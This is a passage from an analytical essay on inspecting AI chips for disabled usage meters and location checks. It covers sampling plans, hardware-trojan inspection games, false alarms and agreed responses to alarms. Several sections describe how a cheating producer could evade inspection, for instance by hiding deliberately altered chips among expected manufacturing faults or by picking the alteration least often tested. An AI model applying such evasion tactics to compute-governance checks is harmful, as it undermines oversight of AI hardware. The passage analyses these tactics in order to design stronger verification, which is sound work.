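| 95,000 | $3.3 billion | $608 million | $24 million |

The whole batch would sell for $3.5 billion, so destroying 300 chips would cost 0.3% of its value. Morgan Stanley's estimate for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system works out to about $55,000 per accelerator, which would raise the figures in the second column by nearly 60%.

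The figures for destroyed chips don't include the laboratory work, which could cost more than the chips. Baker and colleagues give no price for it, but they warn that the faster methods need more equipment and destroy more chips. Inspectors can limit this expense by combining the two kinds of test, as Aarne and Petrie suggest in proposing detailed imaging for only some of the sampled devices. For example, an inspector could test 300 chips without damage and send 30 of them to be taken apart. The 300 tests would have a 95% chance of detecting missing meters if 1% of the batch lacked them. The 30 dissections would have the same chance of detecting a hidden hardware change if it were in 10% of the chips, and would practically always find a visible change to the shared design. The cost would be about $1.1 million plus the laboratory work.

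An agreement could also vary the testing effort by product. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection between design and manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm.

Delay could cost more than the tests. At an interest rate of 8% a year, holding a batch worth $3.5 billion costs about $770,000 a day. At Shavit's rate of about four chips per working day, one inspector would need 15 weeks to test 300 chips, and the delay would cost about $80 million. A team of 25 would finish in three days, and the delay would cost $2.3 million and the work $75,000. The inspectors could instead remove the selected chips and let the rest leave immediately under seal. The producer would avoid most of the delay, but if a test then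 found an altered chip, the other 99,700 would already be on their way to customers.

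## Choosing which alterations to test for

When a random sample includes an altered chip, the inspector still has to run the right test to find the alteration. A producer might disable a usage meter, a location check or a licence lock, and testing one of these features doesn't show whether the others still work. If the inspector doesn't have time to run every test on every sampled chip, the producer will prefer the alteration that the inspector is least likely to test for.

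Researchers who study hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit, also have to choose which alterations to test for. According to the University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection and Prevention*, a trojan can change what a chip does, make it less reliable, leak information or stop it from working. Tests of finished chips either feed in signals meant to activate the trojan or measure physical quantities such as power consumption.

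### One test per chip

*The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) credits Charles Kamhoua and colleagues with the first zero-sum game about trojans, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A malicious manufacturer chooses a class of trojan, and a tester who can't check for every class chooses which ones to look for. According to a summary in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Survivability Through Optimizing Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017), the solution is a mixed equilibrium, and fines and a minimum number of tested classes can deter "rational as well as irrational attackers".

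A game of this kind with two alterations is easy to solve. Suppose that disabling the usage meter is worth 4 to the producer and disabling the location check is worth 1. The penalty for being caught doing either is 4. The inspector can run only one test per chip, and each test always detects the alteration it targets. The producer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Inspector tests the meter | Inspector tests the location check |
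|---|---|---|
| Producer disables the meter | −4 | +4 |
| Producer disables the location check | +1 | −4 |

If the inspector always tests the meter because it matters more, the producer can disable the location check and gain 1 every time. The inspector should therefore choose at random which one to test.

1. Let p be the probability of testing the meter. Disabling the meter gives the producer an average of 4(1 − p) − 4p = 4 − 8p.
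2. Disabling the location check gives p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.
3. The two are equal at p = 8/13, or 62%, where both are −0.92. At any other p, one of them is higher, and the producer would choose that one.

A producer determined to alter something would disable the location check 62% of the time, even though altering the meter is worth more to the producer, because the inspector tests the meter more often.

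A producer who can also comply, for a payoff of 0, would do so here. The inspector doesn't need to use exactly 62%, since any p between 50% and 80% makes both alterations unprofitable. These limits come from the deterrence condition for a single inspection, which requires the detection probability to reach g/(g + b). That threshold is 50% for the meter and 20% for the location check.

The inspector can run different tests on different chips in a batch. If every chip has the same alteration, testing two chips is enough, one with each test. If only 1% of a very large batch has it, the inspector needs 69 meter tests for a 50% chance of detection and 23 location tests for a 20% chance, or 92 in total. Splitting the 92 tests evenly would reduce the chance of detecting disabled meters to 37%, and the producer could then expect to gain about 1 by disabling them. The inspector can announce the split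 of 69 and 23, but must keep secret which chips will get which test.

This plan also deters a producer from using both alterations at once. If 1% of the chips have disabled meters and another 1% have disabled location checks, the total gain is 5, but the chance of escaping both sets of tests is only 40%. The producer would lose 0.43 on average.

The workload grows with the number of alterations on the list. A 95% chance of detecting a given alteration takes 299 tests that can reveal it, so ten alterations that need separate tests take 2,990.

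### Four trojans and two tests

Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, analyse a larger example. A manufacturer inserts one of four types of trojan, which do damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12. A testing facility can check for two types at a time, and it always detects the trojan if it checks for the right type. The fine for a detected trojan is 8. The game is zero-sum, so the manufacturer gains the damage from an undetected trojan and the facility gains the fine from a detected one.

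The facility has six pairs of types to choose from, and many ways of mixing them are equally good. Only the resulting frequency of testing for each type matters. If V is the damage, F the fine and u the manufacturer's average payoff, the facility should test for a type with probability

(V − u)/(V + F),

where u is the value that makes the four probabilities add up to two tests. This gives u = −2.19 and the frequencies in the table.

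| Trojan type | Damage | How often the facility tests for it | How often the manufacturer inserts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35% | 32% |
| B | 2 | 42% | 29% |
| C | 4 | 52% | 24% |
| D | 12 | 71% | 15% |

(The paper prints 0.16 for the last entry, but its equations give 0.145.)

Simpler rules do much worse. If the facility always tested for C and D, the manufacturer would insert B and gain 2. If the facility chose all pairs equally often, it would test for each type half the time, and the manufacturer would insert D and again gain 2 on average. Under the equilibrium plan, the manufacturer would instead lose 2.19.

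The manufacturer accepts this loss only because the game requires it to insert a trojan. If it could insert nothing, for a payoff of 0, the facility would need to test for each type with a probability of V/(V + F). These probabilities add up to 1.24 tests per chip, so one test isn't enough to deter the manufacturer, but two are more than enough. With two tests, the fine can fall to about 3 before inserting a trojan becomes profitable.

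### When players misjudge probabilities

Saad and colleagues also consider players who misjudge how often the other side makes each choice. They use prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, according to which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A player treats a true probability p as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^r),

where r is 1 for a player who judges probabilities correctly and smaller for one who distorts them. At r = 0.5, a 1% chance feels like 12% and a 90% chance like 72%. At r = 0.1, the same two chances feel like 31% and 45%.

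To find the equilibrium, Saad and colleagues simulated players who repeatedly choose the best reply to what the opponent has done so far. The next table shows the facility's average payoff with a fine of 8.

| Facility's r | Manufacturer's r | Facility's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 |

When both players distort probabilities moderately, the facility tests for C and D together 55% of the time, and the manufacturer switches to inserting A and B. The fine at which the two sides break even rises from about 3 to about 4. A facility with severe distortion always includes D in its tests, which leaves A and B poorly guarded. In the last row, the facility repeatedly finds D, but the manufacturer continues to insert it.

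No people took part in these simulations, so they don't show how strongly a real inspector would distort probabilities. An inspectorate can avoid the error fairly easily by calculating the test frequencies in advance and letting a random number generator choose each test. In the simulations, the facility did as well as a rational one against a fully rational manufacturer if its r was at least 0.4.

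### Test budgets and imperfect tests

Some tests cost more than others. Brahma, Njilla and Nan give an example in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations* in which two trojans do damage of 20 and 40, the tests for them cost 10 and 20, the fine is 100, and the buyer runs one test per chip. In equilibrium, the buyer tests for the first trojan 46% of the time and for the second 54%, as if both tests were free. The costs change only the manufacturer's strategy. It inserts the second trojan 50% of the time instead of 46% because the test for that trojan is more expensive. The IAEA manual contains a similar result for strata in which measurements take more effort.

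Brahma and colleagues also calculate the testing budget above which a manufacturer does best to insert no trojans. In their example, the buyer has to test for two trojans with probabilities of 59% and 63%, at an average cost of 36.6 per chip. But this figure depends on the zero-sum assumption, under which the manufacturer loses 80 by supplying a clean chip because the buyer gains 80 from it. A real manufacturer has no such reason to avoid supplying clean chips. If supplying one cost the manufacturer nothing, probabilities of 12% and 21% would be enough, and the average testing cost would fall to 9.8 per chip.

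*Strategic Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types*, by Brahma, Nan and Njilla, has the same problem in a related game where the buyer can run several tests on one chip. It finds that the manufacturer is sure to comply only if the buyer can run more tests than there are types of trojan, but in its formula a manufacturer who inserts nothing still pays the fine. If an honest manufacturer paid nothing, one random test per chip would deter all six types in a game with two classes of three types each, damage of 3 for one class and 2 for the other, and a fine of 25.

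Imperfect tests are a more serious obstacle. Nan, Njilla and colleagues, in *Game and Prospect Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing*, add a probability that a test detects the trojan it targets. Suppose each test in the earlier example of a usage meter and a location check detects its alteration only half the time. The inspector should then test the meter 85% of the time instead of 62%, but the producer can still gain 0.62 on average from either alteration. Deterring both would take an average of 1.4 tests per chip. If each test detected its alteration at most 37.5% of the time, the inspector should always test the meter, because disabling it would still be at least as profitable as disabling a location check that is never tested.

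Nan and colleagues also claim that a manufacturer would never insert any trojan except the two most damaging kinds. This is wrong when fines are large. With the four trojans in the example from Saad and colleagues, a facility that relied on the claim would test only for C and D, and the manufacturer could insert B without any risk.

Nan and Brahma, in *Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types Under Cognitive Biases*, combine imperfect tests with classes that contain several types. One of their examples has two classes of five types each. A trojan is worth 20 to the manufacturer if it comes from the first class and 10 if it comes from the second. The fine is 200, and a test for the right type detects the trojan half the time. The buyer runs one test and looks for the more valuable class 72% of the time. The chance of detection is only about 5%, because the buyer has to guess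 both the class and the type, and the test then has to work. The manufacturer therefore gains about 4 on average, although the fine is at least ten times the value of any trojan. Two well-chosen random tests per chip would make all ten types unprofitable.

### Alterations missing from the list

All these games assume that the inspector has a complete list of possible alterations. A producer who finds an unlisted alteration that none of the tests can reveal gains from it without risk. In the two-alteration example, such an alteration worth 0.5 would be better for the producer than complying, however well the inspector randomised the tests.

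Graf (2016) acknowledges that trojans are hard to capture in a simple model because they take so many physical forms and human adversaries are creative. Graf still considers a mathematical framework useful for judging detection methods, as long as it correctly describes both sides' economic interests.

Inspectors can depend less on the list by including tests that don't look for a particular alteration. For example, a laboratory that takes a chip apart may notice a change nobody had thought of. Suppose a hardware change in 1% of the chips is worth as much to the producer as disabling the location check. Dissecting 23 chips is then enough to deter the change, provided that dissecting an altered chip always reveals it. The 23 chips would cost about $800,000, not including the laboratory work. Dissection wouldn't reveal changes to firmware, which need a separate check.

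Governance features may also be easier to test than chips in general. A buyer looking for trojans has to consider every way a chip could misbehave, while an inspector can check whether the meter counts correctly, whatever the producer did to it. But a trojan can stay inactive until a preset condition triggers it, so a meter altered this way could pass the test and fail later.

Published success rates may overstate how well the tests would work on unfamiliar alterations. Sarihi and colleagues point out that researchers often know the size and location of the trojans in standard test collections, so they can tune their detectors to find those trojans. A real inspector doesn't know whether a chip has been altered at all. Sarihi and colleagues therefore built a collection that mixes altered and unaltered circuits, and found that some altered circuits looked so much like unaltered ones that detectors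 often misclassified them. They expect that no single method will find every kind of trojan, and recommend developing diverse methods.

The games also assume that the inspector knows what each alteration is worth to the producer. Saad and colleagues had no data on this, so they used illustrative values. The Air Force Research Laboratory suggests using machine learning when a defender knows little about an attacker's strategies and payoffs. But a treaty inspector may never see a violation to learn from. Sarihi and colleagues also describe a game in which the attacker deliberately plays badly while the defender is learning.

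Moderate errors in these values may not matter. With perfect tests and a 62% chance of testing the meter, the inspector in the two-alteration example would still deter the producer if disabling the meter were worth up to 6.4 instead of 4, or if disabling the location check were worth up to 2.5 instead of 1. Heavier penalties make the values even less important. If the penalty were 40 instead of 4, the inspector would test the meter 52% of the time, so an inspector who knew nothing about the values could choose between the two tests by tossing a coin.

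## Manufacturing faults and false alarms

A zero-acceptance plan, which raises an alarm at a single defect, works for uranium because containers don't lose material on their own. It is harder to use on chips because a manufacturing fault can leave a chip without a working usage meter, and the inspector's test may misread a chip whose meter works.

### Misread chips

Suppose a test wrongly fails 1% of sound chips. The chance that 299 sound chips all pass is 0.99^299, or 5%, so an honest producer would trigger at least one alarm 95% of the time. A producer that had altered 1% of the chips would trigger one 99.8% of the time, so an alarm would give the inspector almost no evidence of tampering.

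The remedy that needs the fewest extra tests is to test every failed chip again. If the two readings are independent, a sound chip fails both only once in 10,000 times. Retesting adds about three tests per batch and lowers the false alarm probability for 299 chips to 2.9%. With single readings, the inspector would need nearly 1,600 tests and an acceptance number of 22 to keep both error probabilities near 5%.

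A second test helps only if it isn't subject to the same error as the first. A badly calibrated instrument will fail the same unaltered chip twice, so the second test should use different equipment and preferably a different laboratory. Retesting also makes it easier for altered chips to pass. If each test independently recognises 90% of altered chips, only 81% will fail both, and the sample has to grow from 332 to 369 chips.

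When misreadings come from random measurement error, the inspector can also require a larger discrepancy before failing an item. The IAEA manual uses a threshold of four standard deviations. At that threshold, a sound item would fail by chance fewer than 7 times in 100,000 if the errors are normally distributed.

### How often chip features fail

Better tests can't prevent alarms caused by real faults. Suppose the tests are perfect, but 0.1% of the chips leave the factory with a dead meter. A sample of 299 then has a 26% chance of including at least one. A producer that ships one batch a month would average about three false alarms a year.

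No chip company seems to have published how often its security features fail. The nearest public example is a fault in graphics cards. In 2025, Nvidia said that fewer than 0.5% of cards across three models lacked one of the hardware units that help draw images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs*. The company said that the fault was a production anomaly, since corrected, and did not affect AI work. If usage meters failed at a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 299 would raise a false alarm 78% of the time.

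Nvidia's first explanation also omitted the RTX 5080, which the company confirmed as affected after a user reported a faulty card, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Issues Statement On RTX 5080 And 5070*. An inspector therefore can't assume that a producer's first account is complete, or treat an omission as proof of cheating.

Temporary errors in working hardware are much rarer. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about thirty. At the higher rate, an error would disturb a series of 299 one-hour tests only about once in 110,000 inspections.

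The average fault rate can also be misleading, because manufacturing faults often come in clusters. If one batch in 100 has dead meters in 10% of its chips and the other 99 have none, the average is still 0.1%, but only 1% of batches trigger a false alarm. In such a batch, the inspector finds about 30 dead meters in a sample of 299, which looks like a large violation.

An agreement could reduce honest faults by requiring the producer to test every chip's governance feature before declaring the batch. If this screening removed 99% of the faulty chips, a fault rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.001%, and the false alarm probability to 0.3%. The zero-acceptance plan would then be practical again. Screening would work better if the producer and the inspector used the same test, because the producer can't remove faults that only the inspector's test reveals.

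### Tolerating a few defects

Where faults remain, the inspector can raise the acceptance number, c, as commercial buyers routinely do. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, these buyers usually set the chance of rejecting a good shipment (the producer's risk) at 5% and the chance of accepting a bad one (the customer's risk) at 10%.

For a large batch in which a share p of the chips is defective, the probability that n tests find no more than c defects is

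(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c).

Take a plan with 473 tests that tolerates one defect.

1. If the producer has altered 1% of the chips, the sample contains no altered chip with probability 0.9% and exactly one with probability 4.1%. The batch passes 5% of the time, so the detection probability is 95%.
2. If the producer is honest and 0.1% of the chips are faulty, the sample contains none of them with probability 62.3% and exactly one with probability 29.5%. The batch passes 91.8% of the time, so the false alarm probability is 8.2%.

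The next table compares plans that all have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% violation. Its last column assumes that, before the inspection, there was a 10% chance that the producer had altered 1% of the batch and a 90% chance that it was honest.

| Defects tolerated (c) | Tests (n) | False alarm probability (α) with 0.1% faults | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 29% |
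| 1 | 473 | 8% | 56% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 93% |

Tolerating two defects cuts false alarms to a tenth but requires more than twice as many tests. Under the zero-acceptance plan, most alarms would be false even though the inspector already had reason to be suspicious.

These plans depend heavily on the fault rate. At 0.5%, the plan that tolerates two defects would still raise a false alarm 61% of the time. To keep α at 5%, the inspector would need about 3,100 tests and an acceptance number of 22. At 0.01%, the zero-acceptance plan would raise a false alarm only 3% of the time, so there is little reason to tolerate any defects.

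A double sampling plan can save some of the extra tests. Suppose the inspector tests 350 chips, passes the batch if none is defective, and raises an alarm if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, the inspector tests another 164 and passes the batch only if all of them work. This plan also detects a 1% violation 95% of the time, and its false alarm probability is 8.6%. It takes 390 tests on average when the producer is honest, compared with 473 for the single sample that tolerates one defect.

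*Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that double sampling is difficult when tests take a long time or happen off site. A batch of chips might have to wait for a second round of laboratory work. The inspector could avoid part of this delay by collecting all 514 chips at the start and testing the last 164 only if necessary.

### Hiding among the honest faults

Tolerating faults also gives a cheating producer room to alter chips. In a batch of 100,000, a producer with no honest faults could alter about 75 chips and still have an 80% chance of passing the zero-acceptance plan. Under the plan that tolerates two defects, it could alter about 245 with the same chance of passing.

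The producer could also replace accidental faults with deliberate ones. Suppose the parties expect 0.1% of meters to be dead. The producer secretly improves its screening until almost no accidental faults remain, then disables the meters in 100 chips per batch to match the expected defect rate. If the inspector tests 628 chips per batch and tolerates two defects, the chance of an alarm is 2.6% per batch and 27% over a year of monthly batches. In that year the producer would ship 1,200 altered chips, and its test results would look the same as an honest producer's.

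For this reason, the plans above don't count on honest faults to help reveal a violation. At a fault rate of 0.5%, the inspector would need about 1,050 tests if a 1% violation were certain to come on top of the honest faults. Since the producer may have removed those faults, the inspector needs about 3,100.

Whether the hidden chips matter depends on the goal amount. Suppose it is 10,000 chips a year and a plant makes 1.2 million. If the parties tolerate a fault rate of 0.1%, the plant could hide 1,200 altered chips among the faulty ones, which is well below the goal amount. At 1%, it could hide 12,000, which exceeds it. The parties should therefore check that the tolerated rate multiplied by total production is well below the goal amount. If even one altered chip would be dangerous, they can't tolerate any faulty chips, whatever the cause.

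### Investigating an alarm

Once a second test confirms that a chip is defective, the inspector can estimate how many others are defective. The IAEA manual gives a method for this. In its example, inspectors test 48 of 360 containers of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. If they find no defects, they can be 95% confident that at most 21 of the 360 are defective. If they find two, the limit rises to 44.

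For a batch of 100,000 chips, one defect in a sample of 299 gives an upper limit of about 1,600 defective chips. If the inspector tests another 1,000 chips and finds only one more defect, the limit falls to about 480. A larger follow-up sample can rule out a large violation, but it does not show what caused the two defects.

The inspector could also test every chip in the batch. Factories use a version of this rule, called rectification, in which inspectors test every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. Under the zero-acceptance plan with 299 tests and rectification, a cheating producer would get the most altered chips to customers by altering about 334 per batch. The batch would pass 37% of the time, so an average of about 123 altered chips per batch would reach customers.

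Rectification requires no judgement about intent, but manufacturing faults make it require a lot of testing. If 0.1% of chips were faulty, 26% of honest batches would need complete testing, and the average would be about 26,000 tests per batch. And if replacing the chips were the only consequence, the producer could try again every month and ship about 1,500 altered chips a year.

To tell accident from intent, investigators have to look for the cause of the defects. A laboratory can take the defective chips apart and check whether the damage matches a known manufacturing fault. An accident is more likely if the chips all come from one machine or one day's production. Intent is harder to rule out if they come from many machines but all went to one customer.

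The IAEA manual describes a simple way to look for such patterns. Inspectors subtract an expected value from each measurement, add up the differences in order and plot the running total. A change in the line's slope shows where something changed. In the manual's example, measurements of uranium scrap fall into at least three groups, perhaps because the laboratory analysed stored samples in separate sessions. The manual stresses that the plot shows only where to investigate.

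The direction of the errors is another clue. In the manual's fuel plant example, inspectors check 989 containers and find 16 calculation mistakes. A diverter might make such mistakes deliberately to conceal a theft, so the inspectors estimate the mistakes' combined effect on the plant's material balance. The estimate is 212 kg of uranium in the direction that would favour a diverter, with a margin of error of 368 kg either way. The mistakes could therefore have cancelled out, and even the highest value in that range, 580 kg, is far below the goal amount of 1,500 kg.

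Inspectors could use the same reasoning for faulty usage meters. If a faulty meter is as likely to overcount as to undercount, ten faulty meters will all undercount only about once in 1,000 cases. But broken meters may tend to miss operations, so inspectors first need to know how often accidental faults cause undercounting. The method doesn't work for missing meters, since a missing meter always benefits the producer.

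None of this evidence is conclusive against a skilled producer, which could run one production step badly on purpose and blame the machine.

### What false alarms cost

Delay is the producer's most measurable cost. Holding up a batch worth $3.5 billion for a two-week investigation would cost about $10.7 million at an interest rate of 8%. If 0.1% of chips were faulty, false alarms would cost an honest producer an average of $2.8 million per batch under the zero-acceptance plan, compared with $280,000 under the plan that tolerates two defects. The second plan requires 329 more tests, which would cost about $82,000 at $250 each, so the larger sample is worth paying for if the inspectorate sends enough people to finish in the same time. If the tests destroyed the chips, the additional sample would cost $11.5 million at the sale price, and accepting more false alarms would be cheaper.

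Investigations can also expose the producer's designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could demand more detailed test results or, as a last resort, read the inspected party's code, which would violate confidentiality. An inspector who wants trade secrets would then have a reason to raise false alarms.

An investigation takes the inspector's staff away from other sites. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA often responds to certain ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's physical inventory, which the agency calls "time consuming and costly". They give no amount.

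The loss of trust is even harder to measure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that records what AI chips do and checks random samples of the records. Cankaya expects an agreement to "quickly collapse under false positives" if one side treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. This is plausible, but the draft has no data on how many false alarms an agreement could survive.

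The opposite danger is that inspectors stop taking alarms seriously. If dead meters caused all three of a year's alarms, inspectors may assume that the next alarm is harmless too. Cankaya notes that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction.

### An agreed response

To avoid both dangers, the parties can agree in advance on what follows an alarm. Cankaya wants a procedure of increasing disclosure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but doesn't design one in the draft. He considers what an investigation should involve to be partly a political question, and asks readers what lessons the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons might offer.

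Under the draft, an inspected party fails the check outright if it can't produce a record that matches its earlier commitment. If rerunning a computation gives a different result, or the two sides' computers report different outcomes, an investigation follows instead. A similar rule for chips would treat a selected chip that the producer can't present as a violation, and a chip that fails a test as a reason to investigate.

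Baker and colleagues offer a more detailed ladder of responses to ambiguous findings.

1. The inspector asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. A focused investigation follows, for example with a higher sampling rate at the suspect site. The cost gives the inspected party a reason to prevent careless errors.
3. The inspector uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
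4. In extreme cases, the inspector demands that the inspected party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters until the investigation ends.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, even though the evidence remains ambiguous.

For new chips, the counterpart of switching off a cluster would be holding the batch at the plant.

The parties also have to decide how many faults are too many. In Cankaya's system, the inspector's equipment could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the two sides agree on a "budgeted rate" of faults and treat anything higher as suspicious. Chip inspectors could set a similar budget for defective chips. With 299 tests a month and faults in 0.1% of chips, they would expect between three and four defects a year, and an honest producer would exceed a budget of seven in only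 3% of years.

The agreement would need a limit for each batch as well as an annual budget. If the producer altered 1,000 chips in a single monthly batch, the year's total would exceed seven only about a third of the time.

Partial penalties can discourage a producer from using up the budget deliberately. Baker and colleagues propose them to deter a series of ambiguous violations that add up to a significant one. For chips, the penalty could be a fixed fee for every defective chip in the sample, whatever the cause, so nobody would have to prove intent. With 299 tests in a batch of 100,000, each defective chip has about a 1 in 335 chance of being found, so the fee has to exceed 335 times the gain from altering one chip. For a gain of $1,000, that is about $335,000. An honest producer with 100 faulty chips in the batch would pay about $100,000 on average, a tiny fraction of the batch's value.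 But the fee would not deter a government that wanted the altered chips for military use and valued them at far more than $1,000 each.
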